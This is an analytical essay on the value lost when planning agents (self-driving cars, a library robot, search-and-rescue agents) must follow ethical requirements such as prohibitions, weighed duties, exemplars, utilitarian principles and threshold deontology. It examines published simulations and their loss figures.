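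Whether weighed duties lose more value than the narrower prohibition depends on the tolerance, which the developers chose. By interpolation, weighed duties start to lose less at a tolerance of at most 4.1 on task 1, 3.8 on task 2 and 7.5 on task 3. These are upper limits because the true curve lies on or below a straight line between any two of its points. If the study had used tolerances of 1, 2 and 3, weighed duties would have lost more than the narrower prohibition in every run, and if it had used 8, 9 and 10, they would have lost less.

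### More exemplars and a larger loss

The exemplar matching results are the strangest. Adding the proactive exemplars raised the loss from 21.13% to 40.89% on task 1, from 22.35% to 94.43% on task 2, and from 27.92% to 30.28% on task 3. Svegliato and colleagues write that the loss "increases with more moral trajectories" and call the results appropriate for each framework.

Under the paper's definition, another exemplar can only add permitted actions, so adding one can't increase the loss from a given start. The cautious drivers had already demonstrated the fast route along the highway, and it stayed permitted whatever the proactive drivers did. A planner that only minimises time should have ignored the proactive drivers unless they had found a faster route.

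In the illustrated trip, the car instead left the highway and drove from the home to the office along five other roads, past a pizza place, a grocery store and the town hall. This is probably because the added exemplars narrowed the permitted routes. The software may have required the car to drive like the cautious exemplars and also keep to the routes of the proactive ones, or the second set of recordings may have left out the cautious trips on highways. Either would produce the reported behaviour, but the paper does not state this explanation, which is inferred from the results.

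A rise in the maximum over states, like the one caused by the slow trip from the depot, could also change the reported number, but it wouldn't change the car's route from home.

If the added exemplars did act as a restriction, the rise is what we would expect from closing roads. Dividing the two trip times for each task shows that avoiding highways and crowded places made an already cautious trip take 16% longer on task 1, 59% longer on task 2 and 2% longer on task 3. Of the 94.43 points lost on task 2, about 22 came from driving slowly and 72 from the detour. Avoiding highways adds time even when it adds no distance, because a cautious driver takes 71% longer to cover a mile of county road than a mile of highway, and more than three times as long to cover a mile of city street.

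The largest loss in the study, 94.43% on task 2, probably comes from making highways unavailable. A prohibition that covered high speed, normal speed in heavy traffic, highways and the crowded places would presumably have lost the same amount. The figure is therefore not evidence that exemplar matching itself loses a lot of value.

### Separating form from content

Each form had a different list of good and bad driving, so the results do not show how much value is lost to the form of a requirement rather than its content. Where the lists led to the same best policy, the losses were the same, and the larger differences are easy to trace to the lists.

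The simulated city also left out most of the situations where the forms should behave differently. The car sees the traffic before it chooses a speed, so its choice determines with certainty whether it enters a forbidden state. The jump in loss that a prohibition produces at very small risks therefore never appears. The cautious exemplars cover every road in every kind of traffic, so the planner always has a recording for its situation.

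A comparison could separate form from content by writing a single definition of bad driving in all three forms. Suppose a trip covers one mile on each kind of road, ignoring turns, acceleration and discounting, and that driving is careless at high speed, or at normal speed in heavy traffic. Each careless stretch carries a penalty of 1, and low speed in light traffic carries none. At the study's speeds, the amoral car takes 211 seconds.

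| Requirement | Seconds lost | Expected careless stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on all careless driving | 87 | 0 |
| Weighed duties, tolerance 0 | 87 | 0 |
| Exemplars who are never careless | 87 | 0 |
| Prohibition on high speed only | 61 | 0.6 |
| Weighed duties, tolerance 0.6 | 43 | 0.6 |

With no slack, the three forms lose the same amount of value. A developer can relax prohibitions by shortening the list, weighed duties by raising the tolerance, and exemplar matching by recording a less careful driver. The last two rows allow the same expected amount of careless driving, but weighed duties lose 18 seconds less because the planner can choose where to drive carelessly.

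The planner drives at 35 mph on the city street whenever the street is crowded, since that saves 137 seconds each time, and uses the remaining tolerance to speed there on half of the quiet days. The car under the shorter prohibition never exceeds the limit. Counting careless stretches rates the two cars as equally bad, but few pedestrians would agree. The planner would prefer to speed when the street is quiet only if the penalty for speeding past a crowd were more than 3.3 times as large as the penalty for speeding on a quiet street. The study's own car kept to normal speed in heavy traffic, so its penalties probably rose with speed as well as with the number of pedestrians.

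A fuller experiment would plot the loss against the amount and seriousness of the neglect for each form, across many maps, starting points and destinations. It should include actions with small risks, such as taking a road where a diversion occasionally sends the car past a school. It should also close roads and open new ones after the requirement is fixed, and vary the number of recorded trips. The loss would be easier to interpret in minutes, measured from the starting point, than as a percentage of an unspecified value. The simulations used Morality.js, an open-source library, so in principle none of this needs new software. The example code in the npm package *morality* sets up a small grid, forbids three of its cells and solves for a policy in a few lines.

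Earlier work on vehicle control at Stanford University came closer to holding the content fixed. Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*, wrote some ethical considerations as constraints and others as costs. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, had explained why. Avoiding collisions should be a constraint, because smooth steering should never outweigh it, while traffic laws are better treated as costs, because human drivers weigh them against safety and the flow of traffic. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car whose lane is blocked by an obstacle. When both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and never completes its trip. When the same boundaries carry only a cost for crossing, the car can pass on the left if the road is clear, or on the shoulder,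 and finish its trip. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested such design choices on a real vehicle, on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. She used virtue ethics to help set the relative weights of following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic laws, and did not give it a separate constraint.

### Seven developers

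Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether people can use their method. They recruited seven experts in planning and robotics who had experience with Markov decision processes but not with ethics. Each received the model of the city and had to make a car drive to the office from any starting place under two rules. The car could drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average. It could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic.

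Each developer completed two tasks in random order. In one they changed the reward function, and in the other they filled in the duties, penalties and tolerance of the weighed-duties form. The researchers ran each resulting policy from each place in the city, counted violations over ten simulations and compared travel times between the two tasks.

With weighed duties, every policy was as fast as the rules allowed, with exactly one violation. With a modified reward, most policies failed. Some were faster but committed more than one violation, and others committed fewer than one but were slower than they needed to be. Development took an average of 24 minutes with weighed duties and 45 minutes with a modified reward.

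The cars with slower policies lost more time than the rules required because their developers had set the rewards too cautiously. The main simulations leave out this source of lost value. In practice, the value lost to compliance depends partly on how easily people can write down what they mean.

The test did favour weighed duties, though, because a tolerance directly limits the expected number of violations, while a developer who works with rewards has to find a penalty that produces the same limit. Sometimes no single penalty does so for every trip. One example is a trip with one mile each of city street, county road and highway, again ignoring acceleration, where the developer has already ruled out high speed in heavy traffic. A penalty of 30 seconds per violation makes the car break the speed limit only on the city street, which is the one violation per trip that the rule allows. On a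 trip with two such city streets, the same penalty produces two violations. Raising it to 50 seconds reduces the second trip to 0.4 violations, but the first falls to 0.2 and becomes slower than necessary. The researchers observed both excess violations and unnecessarily slow trips.

A rule such as "never save less than a minute by speeding" would have favoured the reward-based method, because it sets an exchange rate, which a reward can express directly. The study had only seven participants, and the paper gives their mean development times without any measure of variation between them. The 21-minute gap is large enough to take seriously, but it applies to one kind of rule, and no participant tried to list forbidden states or choose exemplars.

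## Why some theories set no limit on the loss

The largest loss in the simulated city nearly doubled the length of a trip. In their lane-merging study, Nashed and colleagues write that a car following their utilitarian principle may get a policy that is unsuitable for deployment because of its "unbounded price of morality". The loss can't literally be unbounded in a model with discounting, so the term needs explaining.

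### Limits from the model and limits from the theory

If every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the loss from any state satisfies

$$0\le V^*(s)-V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s)\le\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A policy collects between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ at every step, and the discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the price of morality can't exceed $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$ under any ethical requirement. In the lane-merging model, where a car loses one point for each step it waits, this limit is 100 points when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

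This limit is a poor measure of how bad the outcome is. A car that needs one step to merge, but first waits $k$ steps, loses $99(1-0.99^k)$ points. That is 63 points for a wait of 100 steps, 98 for a wait of 500, and 99 for a car that never merges. The loss stays below 100 only because discounting gives almost no weight to points lost in the distant future. Without discounting, a car that never merges loses infinitely many points.

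"Unbounded" makes more sense as a claim about a theory across many tasks. A theory is unbounded if, for any loss a developer names, there is some task in which complying loses more, and nothing in the theory makes that a reason to stop complying. Prohibitions, weighed duties and exemplar matching are all unbounded too by this standard. If floods turned routes C and D into ten-hour drives, a prohibition on the school zone would make the driver lose 590 minutes. With a tolerance of 0.1, the expected loss would still be 356 minutes.

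A finite weight on neglect does limit the loss. Suppose the planner minimises $L(\pi)+w\,C(\pi)$, where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the expected penalty and $w$ the weight. The amoral optimum has a loss of zero, so it scores $w\,C(\pi^*)$, and the planner's choice must score at least as well. Therefore

$$L(\pi)\le w\,\big[C(\pi^*)-C(\pi)\big].$$

A driver whose fastest route enters the zone once, and who counts each entry as equivalent to a 40-minute delay, never loses more than 40 minutes, however bad the floods are. A theory sets no such limit if it leaves no way to finish the task, if it ranks ethics above any amount of task value, or if it counts only the welfare of others.

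### No way to finish the task

A *dead end* is a state from which an agent can't reach its goal. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, studied planners that try to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, without discounting. If every policy has some chance of hitting a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so the planner can't use expected cost to choose between them.

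Ethical requirements can create dead ends by ruling out every route to the goal. For example, every route to the office might pass through a forbidden zone. If the model includes an action for staying at home, the driver complies by staying there forever, and the loss is as large as the model allows. If the model has no such action, the system is unrealizable. The car that Gerdes and Thornton simulated was in the first situation when it was stuck behind an obstacle.

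Kolobov and colleagues offer two ways to choose a policy when dead ends are unavoidable. One assigns a finite penalty $D$ to failure. In their example, someone remembers only on the day that they have a ticket for a concert in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get them there in time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but if they missed a connection they would miss the concert. That would cost them only the price of the ticket, so a rational traveller takes the airline.

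Simply charging $D$ at each dead end has an odd consequence. Suppose the only action in some state costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$ and leads to the goal with probability $\varepsilon$ and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost is

$$\varepsilon(D+1)+(1-\varepsilon)D=D+\varepsilon,$$

so a state with some hope left is worse than a state with none. Raising $D$ doesn't help. Kolobov and colleagues instead let the agent pay $D$ and give up whenever going on would cost at least that much. This amounts to adding an action that ends the task from anywhere at a cost of $D$.

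The same device would cap the loss from an ethical requirement. If the car may always hand control to its passenger, and the developers count doing so as a loss of 30 minutes, no requirement can make it lose more than 30 minutes in the model. But the cap holds only if giving up is morally permissible wherever the car might do it, and often it isn't. A car shouldn't stop in the middle of a motorway, and a rescue robot shouldn't abandon someone who is drowning. The 30 minutes also includes only what the developers chose to count, and the passenger still has to get to the office after taking over.

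In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent temporarily set aside some of its values, instead of abandoning its task, when no plan satisfies all of them. They call this situation a *moral conflict*. They rank the values so that the agent gives up lower ones first. If it only minimized the number set aside, "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open" would be equally good candidates. Such an agent always has a plan, but finding out whether it faces a moral conflict can take an impractical amount of computation.

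### Ethics before any amount of task value

A finite penalty seems wrong for some failures. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a Mount Everest expedition, where a dead end means a climber's death. Their other method treats the penalty as infinite. The planner first finds the policies with the highest chance of reaching the goal, then picks the one with the lowest expected cost on the trips that succeed. This is *lexical priority*, named after the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

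Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive this ordering from assumptions about preferences. The standard theory of expected utility includes an axiom called continuity. If $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, some gamble between $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$. They replace it, for one catastrophic outcome $o^\dagger$, with an axiom called Safety First:

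$$\varepsilon\,o^{\dagger}+(1-\varepsilon)\,p\ \prec\ q\qquad\text{for all safe } p,q \text{ and every } \varepsilon>0.$$

A gamble with any chance of catastrophe is worse than the worst safe outcome for certain, even if the gamble otherwise gives the best safe outcome. No chance of catastrophe, however small, makes the two options equally good, so no single number can represent these preferences. Shakerinava and colleagues show that a pair of numbers can. The planner compares the probability of safety first and considers the task only to break ties.

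In an example with four time steps, their agent starts between a safer side and a side with a high reward $R$. It goes to the safer side whether $R$ is 10 or ten million, so the diagram doesn't need to give $R$ a value. Each extra unit of reward on the riskier side adds to the loss without changing the policy.

Lexical priority avoids two problems that tolerances cause. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with discounting, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state, so the price of morality doesn't depend on where the car starts. Lexical priority also always yields a policy, as does the ranking that Lee-Stronach considered, even if that policy sacrifices nearly the whole task for a tiny gain in safety.

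A single model rarely needs an infinite penalty. Kolobov and colleagues prove that there is always some finite penalty above which the best policies are exactly those under an infinite penalty. In their example, one action loses 1 unit of value and fails half the time, while another loses 3 units and always succeeds. The safer action loses 2 units more and removes a failure probability of 0.5, so the two tie at a penalty of $2/0.5=4$, and any higher penalty makes the safer action better. If the risk were one in a million, the penalty would have to exceed two million. No finite penalty works for every model, which is why only an infinite penalty sets no limit on the loss.

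Their experiments used six problems from one planning competition and fifteen from another. After looking at the problems, they guessed a penalty of 500, and in every problem it gave a policy that was also best under an infinite penalty. Solving the finite version was at least ten times faster. A developer who picks such a number can check how much value is lost to the last bit of safety, as with the smallest sufficient weights in ethical embedding.

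Agents that learn by trial and error can also follow a ranking. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that maximise a first reward, then a second among the policies that do best on the first, and so on, and cites Asimov's laws of robotics as a task that needs this. A large measured loss in such an agent may be due more to its training than to the ranking. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that earlier methods lacked theoretical guarantees and could fail to reach the goal state.

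Grandi and colleagues let the developer move the task up the ranking. Their example is a hospital robot that is delivering blood and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which delays the delivery, or sound an air horn, which is annoying anywhere and dangerous near an operating theatre. Avoiding danger ranks first and avoiding annoyance second. At a "degree of morality" of 3, the delivery ranks below both, so the robot asks. At 2, perhaps for an urgent delivery, the delivery ranks above avoiding annoyance but below avoiding danger, so the robot uses the horn unless it is near the theatre.

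This protects the task from minor values, but it doesn't weigh them against each other. At a degree of 3, the robot would accept any delay to avoid annoying one person slightly, and at 2 it would annoy everyone on the ward to avoid the shortest delay. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexical objectives suit only cases where objectives can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. Danger near an operating theatre may be such a case, but annoyance surely isn't.

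### Three principles for a merging car

A requirement that counts only other people's welfare can also cause large losses, even though all its weights are finite. Nashed and colleagues define three principles that refer to a *moral community*, the set of agents whose welfare counts. Each member $i$ has its own states and a value function $V_i$. For a car in state $s$, let $\hat V_i(s)$ be the expected value of member $i$'s present state, let $\check V_i^{\,a}(s)$ be the expected value of member $i$'s next state if the car takes action $a$, and let $\tau$ be the tolerance.

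*Act utilitarianism*, after Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, requires actions that come within the tolerance of the best total:

$$\sum_i\check V_i^{\,\pi(s)}(s)\ \ge\ \max_a\sum_i\check V_i^{\,a}(s)-\tau\quad\text{for every } s.$$

The *Golden Rule* looks at each member separately and forbids actions that make anyone worse off by more than the tolerance:

$$\hat V_i(s)-\check V_i^{\,\pi(s)}(s)\le\tau\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } i.$$

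The *veil of ignorance*, from John Rawls's theory of justice, asks people to choose as if they didn't know their own circumstances. Here the developer "veils" some features of the state, such as which lane a car is in. The car's own value must then be close to everyone else's whenever their states differ only in veiled features:

$$\lvert V^{\pi}(s)-V_i(s_i)\rvert\le\tau.$$

In the lane-merging simulations, a state records whether the car is moving, its lane, its position in the queue and how many cars remain in each lane. A car with the right of way can continue or let a car from the other lane go first. The dynamics favour one lane and cars that are already moving. The main results come from a small version with two positions in each lane. Under the optimal amoral policy, a car with the right of way always continues.

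| Principle | No policy passes | Always gives way | Gives way in some states | Always continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | never | 0 to 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | from 3.80 |
| Golden Rule | never | never | 0 to 0.48 | from 0.48 |
| Golden Rule, with accidents | 0 to 0.50 | never | never | from 0.50 |
| Veil over the lane | 0 to 1.69 | never | not shown | from 1.69 |
| Veil over whether the car is moving | 0 to 1.50 | never | not shown | from 1.50 |
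| Veil over both | 0 to 1.78 | never | not shown | from 1.78 |

The numbers are tolerance ranges. For the veil of ignorance, Nashed and colleagues report results only for policies that don't randomise. Act utilitarianism is the only theory that makes the car give way in every state, and it requires the highest tolerance before the car can behave amorally.

Nashed and colleagues repeat on the study's poster that the price of morality doesn't fall every time the policy changes. Act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule, the two principles that rely on predicting the effects of actions, also reach a price of zero through different policies. The only policy that appears under both is always continuing.

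The veil's jump from allowing no policy to allowing the amoral policy follows from its definition. Nashed and colleagues give the other cars the same states as the car itself, and the values of the amoral policy. Let $g$ be the largest difference in amoral value between two states that differ only in veiled features. If the tolerance is at least $g$, the amoral policy passes, and the car loses nothing. If the tolerance is lower, the car would need more than the amoral value in the worse off of those two states to come within the tolerance. No policy can achieve that, so no policy passes. Under this version of the veil, the price of morality is therefore always zero or undefined.

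The Golden Rule with accidents shows the same pattern for a different reason. In this variant, merging carries an extra risk of an accident in some states. At tolerances below 0.50, at least one state has no action that keeps the risk to others low enough, so the planner returns no policy. At 0.50, it returns the amoral policy.

The tolerance of 0.50 is measured in time steps of waiting, so it is less strict than it sounds. If the model treats an accident only as never getting through, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the general bound also limits the victim's loss to 100 points. A 0.5% chance of an accident then adds at most 0.50 to the victim's expected loss, which is within the tolerance. To rule out such a risk, the developers would have to give accidents a separate and much larger penalty.

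The Golden Rule is also more lenient than its name suggests. Neither $\hat V_i$ nor $\check V_i$ includes the point a driver loses during the step. A driver who stays in the same position during the step has the same value before and after, so the printed formula doesn't count the wait as a harm. This may be part of why the car doesn't always have to give way under the Golden Rule, even at a tolerance of zero. Act utilitarianism doesn't have this problem, because every option takes one step and the missing point cancels out.

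### What the car knows about other drivers

Act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule need models of where the other drivers are and of how the car's moves affect them. Nashed and colleagues replaced each model with a uniform guess.

| Model replaced by a guess | Act utilitarianism | Golden Rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | always continues from 3.80 | always continues from 0.48 |
| Where the others are | always continues from 23.43 | no policy below 60, always continues from 60 |
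| How the car affects them | always continues | always continues |
| Both | always continues | always continues |

When the car has no information about where the other drivers are, it needs about six times the tolerance to behave amorally under act utilitarianism, and 125 times under the Golden Rule. When it has no information about how it affects them, it rates every action as equally good for them, so the requirement rules nothing out and the price of morality is zero. A zero can therefore mean either that compliance is easy or that the car can't tell how its actions affect others. An engineer could lower the price of morality by removing the car's model of other people.

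### Why utilitarianism gives no warning

Nashed and colleagues single out act utilitarianism because it always returns a policy. The car has finitely many actions, so one of them always has the highest total utility, however much value the car loses by taking it. Under the other two principles, the planner can fail to find a policy, which at least alerts the developers. Under act utilitarianism, a policy that makes the car give way forever is returned in the same form as any other.

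That explains the lack of a warning better than the lack of a limit. The Golden Rule limits how much a single action may harm each member of the moral community, but not how much value the car itself may lose. Suppose the tolerance is 1 point, and continuing would force the next driver to stop, lowering that driver's value by 2. The car has to give way. If a hundred such drivers come along, it has to give way to all of them, without any constraint failing.

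The prose and the formula also differ on whose welfare the utilitarian sum covers. Nashed and colleagues describe the principle as maximising the utility of all agents, and early in the paper they say it might minimise everyone's total driving time. But the moral community in the experiment is "all other vehicles on the road within a certain distance". The sum therefore excludes the car's own time, which affects the choice only through the task, when several actions satisfy the principle.

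### A queue of n cars

A queue shows how much this omission matters. A car is about to merge, $n$ cars are waiting in the other lane, and one car gets through per step. The merging car loses one step each time it gives way. If it goes first, it loses nothing, and each of the others gets through one step later than if the merging car had gone last.

If the sum covers only the others, giving way to all $n$ cars saves them $n$ steps in total. At a tolerance of zero, our car must go last and lose $n$ steps. If another car joins the other lane at every step, our car never gets through. Drivers stuck behind it don't change this, because each place they lose in the order goes to someone in the other lane.

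Classical utilitarianism counts everyone equally, including the agent. The $n+1$ cars take places 1 to $n+1$, which add up to the same total in any order. All orders are therefore equally good, so the task breaks the tie and the car merges at once. If the sum left out the car's own wait, the car would lose $n$ steps instead of none.

Counting the agent doesn't cap the loss, though. If every other car carries two people and ours carries one, giving way saves two person-steps and loses one, so our car should let all $n$ go first under classical utilitarianism too. The classical version does guarantee that the agent never loses more than the others gain, which is the limit for a finite weight when each person's step counts equally.

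The tolerance doesn't cap the loss either, because it applies to each decision separately. In the version that leaves the agent out, with one person in each car, giving way once saves one driver one step. At a tolerance of 0.99 the car gives way every time and loses $n$ steps, while at 1 it may go first and lose nothing. A tolerance on the total produced the smooth, convex loss curve of weighed duties, but when the tolerance applies to each decision, a tiny change in it removes a loss of any size.

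### The demandingness objection

Philosophers have long objected that utilitarianism asks too much. Someone who can always help one more stranger is like the car with an endless queue, and many people think a theory that requires such a person to keep helping must be mistaken.

York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, argues that this objection should take other possible worlds into account, because how demanding a theory is usually depends partly on what it would require in them. A theory that requires little of people only because they live in easy conditions isn't lenient. This matches the reading of "unbounded" as a claim about many tasks. It also weakens the objection, because York doubts that even commonsense morality avoids extreme demands once all those worlds count. The flooded roads example illustrates the same point for a rule against driving past a school.

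Samuel Scheffler proposed a well-known answer to the objection in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). His *agent-centred prerogative* allows people to give their own interests more weight than those of others, up to some multiple. If the multiple is 3, our car has to give way only when doing so saves the others more than three person-steps for each step it loses. It may go ahead of a car carrying two people, but not ahead of a bus carrying forty.

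This limits the rate of sacrifice but not the total. The car would still lose a hundred steps to a hundred full buses. Capping the total would require either a fixed budget or a multiple that rises with the sacrifices already made. It is also unclear why a car should have such a prerogative. Scheffler justified it by the importance that people's projects have from their own point of view, and a car has no projects. Its passenger does, so the prerogative would have to belong to the passenger, and an empty delivery robot would have a weaker claim to it.

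A budget reverses the usual problem by having the planner minimise neglect while losing no more than a fixed amount of task value. With a 5-minute budget in the school example, the driver takes route B with probability 7/8 and route C otherwise. The expected loss is exactly 5 minutes, with 0.22 expected entries. If routes B and C both close, the driver takes A with probability 3/4 and D otherwise. The expected loss stays at 5 minutes, but the expected entries rise to 0.75.

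A limit on lost value always leaves some policy permitted, since the amoral optimum loses nothing. But it lets neglect of duties grow without limit, which is similar to the danger Nashed and colleagues see in utilitarianism, where the loss can grow without limit. If the roads get bad enough, the planner will return a policy that severely neglects moral duties and report no error. Developers would need an alarm for whichever quantity they leave without a limit.

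### Prohibitions that give way at a threshold

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts them with consequentialists on this point. Many deontologists allow exceptions when enough is at stake. Rawling's *Deontology* describes a threshold constraint as one that forbids a kind of act only up to a certain threshold. Christa Johnson illustrates the appeal of such constraints with two cases. It seems wrong to kill one healthy person to save five dying patients, but implausible that it is wrong to kill one bystander to save millions.

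As a moral theory, threshold deontology offers little help to a driver who is late for work. In Johnson's second case, a disaster for other people overrides the constraint, and no amount of inconvenience to the agent is obviously comparable. The theory is more relevant when the task itself saves lives. A patient may die if avoiding a school zone delays an ambulance by 12 minutes.

Putting a threshold in a planner can have the odd effect that removing an option reduces the loss. Suppose the ambulance has the driver's four routes and must stay out of the zone unless this would lose more than 15 minutes. It takes route C and loses 12 minutes. If roadworks close C, staying out means taking D and losing 20 minutes, so the constraint no longer applies. The ambulance then takes route A, which enters the zone every time, and arrives 12 minutes sooner than it did when C was open.

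The better rule would apply the same budget to the prohibition, following it as closely as 15 minutes allow. With C closed, the ambulance would take D with probability 0.69 and B otherwise, with an expected 0.08 entries. If it couldn't randomise, it would take B.

Somebody has to choose the threshold, whatever happens once it is reached. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) sets out the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's objection that thresholds are hopelessly ad hoc and that deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples. Why should the constraint hold at 15 minutes, or at a thousand lives, and lapse just beyond?

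One reply is that the threshold is merely vague, like the boundary between a hill and a mountain. A planner couldn't use this reply, because its program needs a number. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* also rejects it, in a parallel debate about which beings matter morally, and defends the reply that crossing a threshold brings a moderate change instead of a radical one. Others would drop the sharp line between right and wrong. Seidel (2026), in *How to make progress in moral theory?*, discusses the limits of a proposal by Peterson that counts both duties and consequences and lets wrongness come in degrees.

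The reply that appeals to moderate change seems the most useful for design, because how much the exact threshold matters depends on what happens when the ambulance crosses it. If the whole constraint lapses there, then with C closed, moving the threshold from 19.9 to 20.1 minutes changes the result from one certain entry to none. Under the budget rule, moving the limit from 15 to 16 minutes changes the expected entries by less than 0.02. The choice of 15 is still somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but that is much less objectionable when a small change in the limit has so little effect.

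## Simulations of a library robot, a rescue vehicle and the insulin dilemma

For their 2020 paper, Svegliato and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a library, modelled as a grid, from a start square to a goal square. The robot moved one square at a time in any of the four directions, with a small chance of slipping sideways, whereas a car in the simulated city that chose low speed always drove at low speed. The robot had two duties, "quiet operation" and "personal space", which it neglected by being too loud or too close to a person.

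The robot can neglect a duty by accident if it slips. When it aims for a square two away from a reader, it may land right next to them. Under weighed duties, this risk counts as the penalty times the chance of a slip. A prohibition would forbid the move, which can have odd results even on a tiny grid.

In the example code on npm, the grid has three rows and five columns. Counting row by row from zero, the three forbidden squares are corners:

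| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | forbidden | open | wall | wall | forbidden |
| Middle | open | open | wall | wall | open |
| Bottom | forbidden | open | open | open | goal |

Suppose a robot on this grid slips to each side 5% of the time and stays put when it hits a wall. In the first square of the middle row, every move risks landing in a forbidden corner, so the robot must never enter that square. In the second square of that row, moving up or down risks slipping into the first, so the robot may only push against the wall on the right and wait for a slip. Reaching the bottom row then takes 40 moves on average instead of about one. With a penalty of 1 per forbidden square entered and a tolerance of 0.01, the robot could move down directly.

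### One point on the loss curve

The library robot took a longer path when it had to follow its two duties, and the price of morality was 12.7, or 15.2%. If the percentage is relative to the value of the optimal amoral policy, that value has a magnitude of about 84, in units that the paper doesn't define. The software tags the squares where the ethical and amoral policies choose different actions. Only those squares can contribute to the loss, because the gap is zero wherever both policies take the same action.

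The robot had one tolerance, so the demonstration gives one point on the loss curve and doesn't show how quickly the loss falls. To say more, we would need the tolerance and the amoral path's expected penalty, but the paper gives neither.

Suppose the tolerance was 2 and the amoral path's penalty was 6. If the 12.7 is the loss from the start, convexity would put the loss at 19.05 or more at a tolerance of zero, and at 6.35 or less at a tolerance of 4. If the amoral path's penalty were 20 instead, the lower bound at zero would be only 14.1. A developer would want to know how steeply the loss rises just below a tolerance of 2 before tightening the requirement, but these bounds barely constrain that. The 12.7 figure also doesn't show which duty caused the detour. Solving the problem again with each duty alone would help identify it, and solving it at a few more tolerances would trace the curve.

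### Five rescue agents

The library robot's planner found the best policy its duties allowed, but many agents follow simpler procedures. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes agents with built-in directives that override a user's orders. The agents use hierarchical task networks, which break a task into smaller tasks until only simple actions remain. One version stops when it detects that it is violating a directive, and another changes its plan.

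In September 2026 the same researchers published a comparison of five such agents in simulated search and rescue. Each mission took place on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, a safe haven in one corner and five randomly placed 4-by-4 hazard zones. Entering a hazard zone violated a norm. The user assigned one victim to the agent, which could carry two at a time. Victims who had waited 45 time units could no longer be rescued.

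| Agent | Hazard zones | Other victims |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | enters them | ignores them |
| Utilitarian | enters them | stops for them if that raises utility |
| Deontic | avoids them | ignores them |
| Combined | avoids them | stops for those outside hazard zones if that raises utility |
| Dutiful | avoids them | same as the combined agent, but at most once per mission, and only if it can still rescue the assigned victim in time |

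An agent considered stopping only for victims within five squares, and only while it was moving and had room to carry someone.

Each agent ran on the same 1,000 random missions under two conditions. In the first, moving into a hazard square took six time units instead of one. In the second it took one, like any other move, but still counted as a violation.

| Agent | Assigned tasks completed, with the time cost | Without it | Norm violations |
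|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 0.726 | 1.000 | some |
| Utilitarian | lowest of the five | 0.633 | most, with the time cost |
| Deontic | 0.813 | 0.811 | none |
| Combined | low, but above the utilitarian | 0.507 | none |
| Dutiful | 0.812 | 0.811 | none |

The dutiful agent rescued the most people when hazards took extra time, followed by the combined agent. Without the extra time, the dutiful agent rescued 1.540 people per mission and the combined agent 1.361.

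### An apparent gain from ethics

With the time cost, the deontic agent completed 8.7 percentage points more of its assigned tasks than the amoral agent. This difference seems to give a negative price of morality, which the definition rules out.

The amoral agent can do worse than the deontic agent because it follows orders rather than minimising travel time, and may take a shorter route through a hazard zone even when a longer one would be faster. Suppose the direct route to a victim is 30 squares long and four of them are hazardous. It takes $26+4\times6=50$ time units, but the victim's deadline is 45. A hazard-free detour of six extra squares takes 36 units and meets the deadline. An amoral planner that minimised travel time would take the detour too. Every hazard-free route is open to it, so it could always do at least as well as the deontic agent.

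The condition without the time penalty gives a better estimate of the loss. The amoral agent completed every assigned task in that condition, which no policy can beat, and the deontic agent's completion rate was 18.9 points lower. The loss from the hazard rule is at most this large, and it may be smaller because a better compliant agent might have rescued more of the assigned victims.

The deontic agent probably couldn't have rescued many more victims. Five random 4-by-4 zones cover about 18% of the grid on average, allowing for overlaps. If the simulation scatters victims evenly, about 18% of the assigned ones are inside a zone, where no compliant agent can reach them. That would account for nearly all of the deontic agent's failures, so the loss seems to come almost entirely from these victims rather than from longer routes.

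In the first condition, an amoral planner that minimised travel time would probably have completed nearly all its tasks, because a victim inside a single zone is at most two squares from its edge and reaching them adds no more than ten time units to the journey. The hazard rule would then have caused a loss of almost 19 points in both conditions, although the comparison with the amoral agent gives a gain of 8.7 in one and a loss of 18.9 in the other.

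A study can avoid this problem by including an amoral agent that optimises the same measure the study reports. If the agents were judged by how many people they rescued, the dutiful agent would again seem to gain from its ethics. Without the time penalty, it rescued 1.540 people per mission, while the amoral agent presumably rescued only the one it was assigned, because it wasn't trying to rescue anyone else.

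### Abandoning the assigned victim

Without the time cost, the utilitarian agent completed 63.3% of its assigned tasks and the deontic agent 81.1%. If stopping for other people and avoiding hazards caused independent failures, an agent that did both would complete $0.633\times0.811=51.3\%$ of its tasks. The combined agent completed 50.7%, which is very close to this, whereas adding the two losses would predict 44.4%.

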